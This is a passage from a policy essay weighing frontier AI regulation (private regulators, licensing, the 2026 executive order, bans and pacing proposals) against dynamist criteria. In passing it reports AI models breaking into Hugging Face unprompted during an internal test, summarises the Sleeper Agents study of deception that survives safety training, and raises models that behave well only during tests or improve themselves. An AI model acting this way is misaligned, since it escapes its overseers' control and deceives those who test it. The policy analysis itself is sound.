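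Ball's reasoning is Hayekian, and he thanks Postrel and Thierer in his acknowledgements. Nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI, so he wants a process that can discover it. One private regulator might specialise in open models and another in startups that sell AI agents. Some might use AI to write new tests or monitor companies continuously. Ball asks why people who distrust monopolies elsewhere accept one in regulation. His system would also compete with ordinary tort law, because a developer could stay out and risk lawsuits instead.

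Ball also worries that AI companies, or lawyers, doctors and teachers whose work AI threatens, might capture a single government agency. Those professionals could persuade the agency to require a licensed professional to review whatever an AI system produces in their field. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly, and he would not give his commission broad power to make rules.

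Much of this comes from "Regulatory Markets", a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its private regulators would also need a government licence and compete for customers. The main difference is that the paper would require every company to choose a regulator, with the option to switch, while Ball makes joining voluntary and offers legal protection as the reward. His version leaves more room for dissent, but a reckless company could refuse to join and face only the courts, which would do little to deter it if it could never pay for the damage.

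### Shopping for the weakest regulator

If companies can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one. Ball's safeguard is a form of collective punishment. Suppose Companies A and B both use a lax regulator, and B's badly supervised model causes a major harm. The commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. A therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator that attracts careless companies.

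The strength of that reason depends on how likely A thinks revocation is. If the lax regulator saves A $20 million a year, and losing the protection would cost it $500 million, A should go elsewhere only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 4%. It might reasonably think the chance is lower. The commission would find it very hard to close a regulator that certified most of the leading companies, because doing so would expose a whole industry to lawsuits over one company's failure. The safeguard would work better if the commission could also impose smaller penalties, such as barring a regulator from taking new customers.

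Independence is another problem because many of the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies or soon will. Since the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports. Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI. He suggests requiring regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. These rules are sensible, but strict versions would leave fewer qualified people to hire.

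Even if the safeguards work, someone whose bank account is emptied by a criminal using a certified model could sue the criminal, who may be impossible to find, but not the developer. In return for giving up that claim, outsiders get a yearly inspection meant to prevent the crime. This is a better bargain for catastrophes, where the developer could not have paid most of the damages anyway, than for ordinary fraud, where it could. Ball's $500 million limit would protect developers from the smaller claims, where the bargain is worse for outsiders. A legislature that liked his plan could instead require certified companies to pay into a compensation fund for victims.

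Legislators have taken up the idea. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed state-approved private certifiers whose certification would give developers a defence in some lawsuits. Other state bills call such certifiers "independent verification organizations." In April 2026, Winter and Bullock wrote that the basic idea was sound and that they would support a well-designed bill. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois passed do not offer developers a legal defence in return for certification. Illinois makes its audits compulsory, and the bill's text leaves people's existing legal rights in place.

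### Building the capacity to regulate

Winter and Bullock's main reply to Ball is that private regulators need a competent government to supervise them. Ball himself doubts that legislatures will provide one. He complains that Congress has underfunded the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support its work. A legislature could underfund his commission in the same way.

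Their own strategy, "radical optionality", puts that capacity first. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but spend whatever it takes to be able to regulate well if it became necessary. Recruiting experts and learning to handle companies' secrets takes years, so a government that waited for an emergency would probably regulate clumsily. Winter and Bullock would therefore have governments test models, pay technical staff more, and perhaps keep a reserve of outside experts. They also favour audits, as well as disclosure duties like those in the state laws.

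The burden on companies would be small. For example, an abandoned federal reporting rule from the Biden years would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Taxpayers would pay for most of the programme. Winter and Bullock think it would be worth funding even if there were a 95% chance that the money would be wasted, because AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They want detailed, confidential reports to go to the federal government, since states generally lack the means to protect and use them. This argument counts against California's practice of sending such reports to its emergency services office.

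A dynamist may object that governments tend to use the powers they have, and that an agency with hundreds of AI experts and a list of every frontier developer will look for something to do. Winter and Bullock take this seriously, but reply that most of their measures inform the government without helping it coerce anyone, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also left wider emergency powers out of their programme, citing a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation.

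That example casts doubt on one of their safeguards, White House supervision of agencies, because the White House can hardly restrain an abuse that it supports. It would be safer for the government to build up knowledge in advance than authority. An agency could then test models and read reports, but it would need a new statute before it could order a company to do anything else.

The drawback is that legislation is slow. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Winter and Bullock mention "if-then" rules, which also give officials authority in advance but let them use it only after a specified event occurs. Companies can read these rules beforehand, and Hayek would probably have preferred them to an emergency decree.

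### Results on the five tests

Disclosure laws pass four of the tests as long as officials punish only missing, false, broken or uselessly vague policies. They leave companies free to use what they know, make promises more credible, help critics, and let each company write its own detailed rules. Toner doesn't claim that they pass the generic-units test, and the results are mixed because the laws describe catastrophes in terms that would suit any technology but select developers by a compute threshold that will soon be out of date. A law that lets officials rewrite companies' policies would fail the test of acting on one's own knowledge, even if it were called a transparency law.

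Compliance audits do about as well as disclosure. Adequacy audits should come from several bodies with different standards, or they will turn into a single safety code. Ball's plan does better on nested frameworks than any law in force, and competition among regulators should expose bad standards sooner. Its weakness is that people outside the framework lose a legal claim without having chosen a regulator. Radical optionality mostly involves spending, which the criteria were not designed to judge. Its reserve powers pass the commitments test only if the conditions for using them are fixed in advance.

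These measures do not guarantee that a dangerous model will be withheld. Under SB 53, a company could publish an accurate report that its model poses a grave danger and release the model the same day, if the company's own framework allowed it.

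## Licences and approval before release

People use "licensing" for at least four arrangements, which differ in what a developer must do before going ahead:

- Registration: the developer files its name, owners and contacts, and officials cannot refuse a complete form.
- A licence for the developer: a company needs permission to be in the business at all, as a bank does.
- Approval of each model: anyone may build a model, but every release needs permission, as every new drug does.
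- A power to block or recall: the company may release its model unless the government steps in and gives a reason.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines several of these. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July, and it was still in committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Large developers would have to register and pay a fee before developing or running a frontier model. The private bodies that assess the very largest developers would need a licence, but the developers themselves would not. No model would need approval, though the Secretary of Commerce could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

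In a passage that Toner quotes, Postrel objects that stasis "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions." Licensing developers does this most directly, because a newcomer has no model to test yet and the board can only judge its plans, staff and finances. Requiring approval for each model does the same if the applicant must persuade officials that the model is "safe", but much less so if the applicant only has to pass a published test. If the government instead has the power to block a release, it must justify doing so.

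Registration requires no justification, but that could change. The James Madison Institute warns that China turned a registration process into a licensing regime, and that the Chinese government can now veto the AI products its citizens use.

### The licensing debate of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most powerful AI models. Two months later, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance. Licensing was only one of the paper's options, but Toner recalls that policy people worried about existential risk treated licensing as their standard recommendation for months.

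Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, replied that same July in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as nobody can make a pen that cannot write a blackmail note. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore deny the public access to the models themselves and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But some people inside the companies would still have the full model. If AI became very powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments regulating them.

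Others would then try to steal the full model, bribe someone for it or train their own. Howard thought governments could not stop them without monitoring personal computers, because gaming chips can also train AI. Licensing would make the concentration worse, since a newcomer would need permission to match the leading companies, and the board that gave permission might become the most powerful group in the world.

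He wanted governments to regulate uses instead, with liability for those who cause harm, disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for places such as chemical laboratories. He argued that a model is a mathematical function, so developing one cannot cause harm until somebody uses it.

Howard's argument about power has held up better than that last claim. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, before any customer was involved. Howard could correctly answer that a test is a use, but a law on uses would then have to apply inside the laboratory, where he did not want regulators to go. His claim about gaming computers is also too weak to support his conclusion, because a licence that covered only the largest training runs could miss many small ones and still delay the first appearance of a dangerous ability.

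Toner helped organise two policy workshops in August 2023 on how a licensing regime, or something similar, could work. The organisers concluded that licensing was not feasible, at least at that time, which did not surprise her. State legislators later reached a similar result. According to CSIS, the most demanding state bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

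### The voluntary review of 2026

The federal government returned to the idea after models became good at breaking into computers. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026 but decided against it hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that this version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

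The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it even to trusted partners.
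3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. But within weeks, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations (RANE, 2026). OpenAI added that it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and added that the administration had already revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, over security fears. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes the same charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

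Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, which is a strange choice on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so review before release is most valuable for open models.

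Some open developers are also unhappy with the exemption. Fortune (2026) reports that some smaller and open-source laboratories fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, though officials said they were talking to many more companies. More than 25 organisations from left and right have asked for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). In their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they accept that some parts may have to stay secret but ask for the standards, requirements and procedures. This distinction is reasonable, since a school can publish the syllabus and the pass mark without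 publishing next week's exam questions. The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Hayek would object that nobody outside the meetings can know the rule. The order would be easier to defend if it were either truly voluntary or properly legislated. As it stands, a company that refuses has to guess what the government will do next and has no decision to appeal.

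### Amodei's answer to the knowledge problem

Dario Amodei argued for going further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that same June. He himself raises the Hayekian objection that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, so their rules tend to be both burdensome and ineffective. He pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

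Amodei thinks both points were decisive in 2023 and 2024. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the worst ones. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that when a list of requirements is rigid, ones that hardly matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A statute is also much harder to amend than a company's policy. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, partly to gather evidence for a more precise law later.

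He believes the evidence now exists. Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to computer security. He compares such models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly made. He wants outside experts to test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thinks the government should be able to block or withdraw any model that poses an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

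This answers part of Hayek's objection. A regulator can test whether a model can break into a hospital's network without knowing what the model is worth to millions of customers. But proving that a danger exists does not supply the agreed tests that Khan found missing. By Amodei's account, only the cyber risk has clearly arrived. He writes that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come soon after. His reply is therefore convincing for cyberattacks, but it relies mostly on forecasts for the other risks.

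Amodei is also an interested party. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. But the powers the proposal would give officials matter more than his motives.

The aviation comparison makes the proposal sound more like a licence than it is. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. In the policy framework that Anthropic published with the essay, a developer would test its models, publish the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator, but it would not have to wait for an official's signature before each release. In one of the enforcement options, an agency could act only if it found one of four faults:

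- The company had not completed and published the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the fault, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

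### Aircraft, drugs, reactors and hairdressers

Aviation is the most encouraging precedent because many of its tests are narrow and public. To certify an airliner, a manufacturer must show that a full load of passengers and crew can get out within 90 seconds using only half the exits. Any manufacturer can read the rule, and passing depends on a measured time. The process is still slow. The FAA says that certifying a completely new type of aircraft takes five to nine years.

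Aviation also shows what can go wrong when regulators rely on a company's own people. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor then contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Like aviation, frontier AI has few manufacturers and a product that can kill bystanders. But engineers have a much better understanding of why aeroplanes fly than of why models behave as they do, and aircraft designs change much less often than models.

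In that respect AI is closer to drugs, which researchers often have to try in order to understand. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European process, with most of that time spent on trials on patients. A delay that long would be absurd for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, after seven years a developer would need about one sixteen-thousandth of the original amount (4^7 = 16,384). A hobbyist could build a system with the same ability by the time the first company got approval. Over a 30-day review, the same rate of progress would reduce the compute needed by only about 11%.

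A 1938 US law gave the FDA a deadline, initially 60 days, to object to a new drug. If it did not object in time, the company could sell the drug. In 1962 Congress began to require explicit approval, along with proof that the drug worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from roughly 40 a year to 16. The 1962 law was probably not the only cause, because drug innovation also slowed in Britain, though by less.

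The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, which is the best argument for giving officials discretion. The drug caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly sending back the application, because she found the evidence of safety weak and would not be hurried. Routine tests at the time did not look for harm to unborn children, so a fixed list of tests would probably have let thalidomide through.

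Since 1992 the FDA has again worked to deadlines, but a drug is no longer approved automatically when the agency misses one. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but the finding is plausible because a deadline may make an overworked reviewer less careful.

Nuclear power is the usual example of how slow and expensive licensing can become. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its application for one design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the certification became final in January 2023. Reactors resemble frontier AI in that an accident could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. But AI models, unlike reactors, can easily be copied and moved. Delaying a release also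 does less for safety if a foreign competitor can release a similar model in the meantime.

Occupational licensing is the best-studied example of requiring permission to enter a business, though licensed jobs such as hairdressing have little to do with catastrophe. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing went with significantly higher prices in 9 of 11 studies of prices, and with better quality in only 2 of 12 studies of quality. These results count heavily against a licence for AI developers that depends on credentials or on a board's opinion of the applicant. They are much less relevant to testing a particular model for a particular danger, because few of those boards did comparable testing.

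### Discretion, delay and capture

The strongest objection to approval before release is that it lets officials demand concessions in return. The James Madison Institute points out that a government can do this when a company needs its permission to earn revenue. The first concession might be a sensible safeguard, but a later one might concern what the model says about the president. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that companies already face case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The Department of War's treatment of Anthropic, which Winter and Bullock cite, suggests that the danger is real.

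Supporters of approval reply that careful drafting can remove most of the discretion. The law can name the dangers, publish the tests, set a deadline, allow an appeal, and have private testers do the work. Anthropic's list of possible safeguards would limit discretion considerably. The agency might have to go to court to impose any penalty, except perhaps for a short time in an emergency. It could not act on its own opinion of a model's risk and would have to treat equally capable models alike. Developers could challenge a decision through a fast-track review.

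These safeguards would help a great deal, but they would move some of the discretion instead of removing it. Somebody has to decide whether an evaluator had "sufficient" time or whether a risk is "significant". If the agency may not decide whether a risk is significant, the evaluator will. Companies might then look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would work better than letting companies choose, provided there are enough good evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to approve all private testers and to keep its own power to act if they fail.

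The FRONTIER Act has both good and bad provisions. Under one of the bad ones, private assessors would judge whether a company's safeguards reach "acceptable levels", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to add up the future benefits of a general-purpose technology and compare them with the probability of catastrophe, on which expert estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Officials, like everyone else, are probably unable to do this reliably.

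The bill's emergency power is much better drafted. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary of Commerce made a new finding. Each order would have to state what would end it. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could then go to court.

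A law that sets deadlines to prevent delay also has to say what happens when the regulator misses one. Under OpenAI's proposal, a federal agency would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any, and a company could release its model if the agency was late. Khan points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as the agency's capacity. A legislature could make it meaningless by cutting the agency's budget. But if the company had to keep waiting after a missed deadline, the agency could block a model by doing nothing. Accrediting several testers would ease this problem, because a company could take its model to another if one was too busy.

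Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to fix. It often happens because those companies know the most about the subject. A fixed testing cost also favours large companies, even if nobody intends it to. If testing cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of annual revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue and 10% from one with $50 million. The government could pay for newcomers' tests, which would be a small expense compared with the harm of losing a competitor. It could also publish every proposed change to the tests, so that rivals and outside researchers could object before the largest companies' methods became law.

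Just Security raises a different worry, that the June order will give more power to both industry and the White House. Private testers would not prevent this if the same few companies and officials chose them out of public view.

### One model, two procedures

Suppose a startup has trained a model that writes software unusually well. The company spends $10 million a month while it waits to release the model.

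In the country of Arland, the law forbids releasing a frontier model until a board is satisfied that it is safe. The board asks one startup about cyberattacks, then about unemployment, then about whether it has enough experienced managers. Each round takes three months. After nine months and $90 million, the startup still does not know what would satisfy the board. A board member used to work for the startup's largest competitor, and nobody can tell whether that matters.

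In neighbouring Borland, the law lists a few dangers and a test for each. For cyberattacks, an accredited tester has 30 days to try the model on 20 newly built copies of typical company networks, and the model fails if it breaks into more than two. One company's model breaks into six, so the company adds safeguards and pays for a second test on new networks. This time the model breaks into only one, so the company may release it. The process has taken about two months, and the delay has cost the company $20 million.

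Borland's test uses too few networks to reliably rule out passing by luck. A model that would break into a fifth of such networks on average, twice the permitted rate, would still have about a 21% chance of passing by breaking into two or fewer out of 20. A company that could retest the same model would have an even chance of passing within three attempts. With 100 networks and a limit of ten, the chance of such a model passing on a single attempt falls below 1%. Borland should therefore use more networks, and testers should report every attempt.

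| Test | Arland's open-ended licence | Borland's pass/fail test |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | The startup must guess which methods the board likes. | It can make the model safer in any way that works. |
| Generic units | The board can consider anything about the company. | The law describes dangers that any model might pose. |
| Commitments | Nobody can plan a release date or rely on earlier decisions. | The company knows the pass mark and the deadline in advance. |
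| Criticism and competition | A rival's friends can keep a newcomer waiting. | Newcomers can get in if they can afford the test, and critics can check the method. |
| Nested frameworks | One board decides for everyone. | Testers can compete on method, though all must apply the same pass mark. |

Borland does better on every test, but Arland's board has one advantage. An alert board member might notice a danger that nobody had thought to list, as Kelsey did. Borland could get some of this benefit by adding an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, so that the government could stop a release for a limited time if it could show a court what the danger was. Somebody would still have to see the danger before release, and they might have no reason to look for it if the model behaved well only during tests.

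Borland can also write this kind of law only for dangers that testers know how to measure. Cyberattacks probably qualify, because a network is either broken into or it isn't. Loss of control doesn't qualify yet. If legislators told testers to fail any model that might escape its owners' control, the result would depend on each tester's opinion, and the startup would again be subject to other people's judgment, as it would be with a board.

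## Bans, pauses and waiting periods

Bad wording does more damage in a ban than in a licence, because a company whose model fails a published test can improve the model and try again, which a ban often doesn't allow. The bans that legislators, campaigners and AI companies proposed in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly in what they forbid. Some forbid a use of AI, such as designing a biological weapon, some forbid a trait, such as the ability to deceive people, and others limit how capable a model may become or how fast developers may improve it.

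### Forbidden uses

Developing a biological weapon has been a crime in the United States since 1990, whatever tools a person uses. A ban on using AI to develop one would add little unless it also required AI developers to refuse requests for help.

Other dangerous uses are not yet crimes. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Suggested red lines included giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation.

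A ban on machines that can launch missiles would work very differently as a law from a ban on models that can copy themselves. A general knows whether a machine can launch the missiles under her command, and that ban would still make sense if engineers replaced every current AI technique. But a developer may not know that a model can copy itself until somebody tests it or the model does so.

Bans on uses, though, apply to what people do with AI, so they don't cover what AI systems do without being asked, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Some legislators therefore want to ban systems based on what they can do.

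### Forbidden traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently forbid building or deploying a system that outperforms humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Sanders and Casar used a broader definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released before the bill. It also covered systems that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

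The Act would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. For any model the Act doesn't ban outright, they would have to submit plans before developing it and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

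People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty." The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has supporters inside AI companies but is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

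The most far-reaching part of the Act would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", even for use inside a company. The Act defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

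Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that this would outlaw the models leading companies are building now. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Anthropic's figures also support this reading. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026 AI systems were doing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Whether a quarter of the work counts as automation is debatable, but a prosecutor would have a reasonable case. The Act also punishes recklessness, so a company could not defend itself by saying that it never meant to build such a system.

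Supporters could fairly reply that if today's best models are dangerous, the law should cover them. But the bill would then work more like an immediate ban on the leading models than a ban on a future technology, and setting up the department would not lift it.

A developer might avoid the restriction by removing the dangerous capability, since the new agency would supervise such removals, according to the sponsors' summary. Removal makes sense for help with nerve agents, but it is much harder for deception, because a model that can write a convincing con artist in a novel can probably also write a convincing lie.

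The ban on deceptive systems could also stop safety research. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave deceptively, then showed that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Unless the law made an exception, this kind of experiment would become a crime, as would building a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which defenders used to find flaws in their own software.

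Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This narrower ban would need to define that phrase. Reason notes that the September bill uses it once and never defines it.

### Limits on ability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

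Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

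Perplexity has advantages for a rule because it is a number that testers can compute quickly, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a model's answers. But it has no obvious link to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models beat people at predicting the next token, though those models were worse than people at most other things.

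Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thinks the measure is easy to game. Companies normally game tests to make a model look better than it is, but under this limit they would want it to look worse. A model can become somewhat worse at predicting text while staying just as good at writing software.

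Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. The limit would then steer engineers towards one method, which Postrel's first criterion is meant to prevent. The limit could also increase the danger if models trained that way turned out to be harder to control.

### Waiting periods

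The same day that OpenAI made its proposal, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

1. Risk assessments, which companies would complete each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Mandatory testing by government agencies or by outside organisations that they license.
3. Embedded evaluators, who would have roughly the same access as employees.
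4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
5. Pacing the frontier, so that safety work has time to keep up with what models can do.

The government could also block a release, or even internal training, if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable."

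The most original part is the speed limit, which would require a company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei explains that self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips, so a ban on all use of AI in AI research would prohibit a lot of ordinary engineering.

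Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Many critics think these waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude would reach a critical level of ability within six more generations. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. In practice, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, account for this and estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimates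 that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Even a short wait would be useful if evaluators used it to look for dangers. It would then resemble Borland's 30-day test, but apply before internal use. It would be less effective at slowing development, because a company could divide one large improvement into ten small ones, none "significantly" greater than the last.

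A dynamist should look most closely at the agency's power to lengthen the wait. The rule still forbids a danger if the agency can use that power only when testers have found one. But if the agency can also extend the wait because progress is faster than officials would like, the rule directs an outcome, the pace of change.

### Buterin's soft pause

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. He would start with liability and use this measure only if liability proved too weak.

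Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needed three signatures a week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one company's computers running while shutting down its rival's.

This design is unusually even-handed, and it keeps officials out of decisions about particular models. But it is very blunt, because a hospital's large computers would stop along with everyone else's if they used the same hardware. Industrial AI would also need permission every week, even in years when nobody had a reason to refuse it.

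### The case that a ban can be a framework rule

Unlike a licence, a plain ban gives officials nothing to bargain with. If nobody may train a certain kind of system, no company has to win a board's approval or worry that a rival has connections there. Developers know what the law forbids before they spend any money, and they can try everything else without asking permission. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, for example, and genetics has still flourished.

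A narrow ban also requires less of legislators than general supervision of the industry does, because they need to understand only one danger well enough to describe it and don't have to judge every safety method. If that danger is an unrecoverable harm, the ban protects all other experiments by prohibiting one that could end them.

Genetics also provides a good example of a pause. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to take stricter precautions with more dangerous experiments. Most of the work then resumed. American officials issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later as the experiments proved safer than many had feared.

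Some critics of AI regulation now accept a slowdown. Dean Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than today.

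### The case that it cannot

The cloning ban stopped work in one small branch of genetics. A limit on AI's general ability would affect every field that uses AI, because a more capable model might find a new antibiotic as well as a new weapon. Nobody can list the discoveries such a limit would prevent, so most of the harm would go unseen. In dynamist terms, the limit would also prevent criticism by example, since nobody could build a more capable system to show that it was safe.

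Little money was at stake in the Asilomar pause, and researchers could learn safely by working with weakened bacteria. An AI company that pauses may lose billions of dollars, and it is much less clear what it would have to learn before restarting.

These limits also need constant revision. OpenAI's proposal provides for revision, and the Act's compute threshold already covers models from 2024. Each revision gives companies a chance to negotiate for a limit that suits them.

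### The monitoring that a ban needs

Enforcement is easiest while dangerous training is expensive. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in a large training run. A run of 10^25 operations therefore takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

or about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. Inspectors could find an installation that size. If the compute needed for the same ability falls fourfold a year, however, three of those chips would be enough after five years. They would fit in a cupboard.

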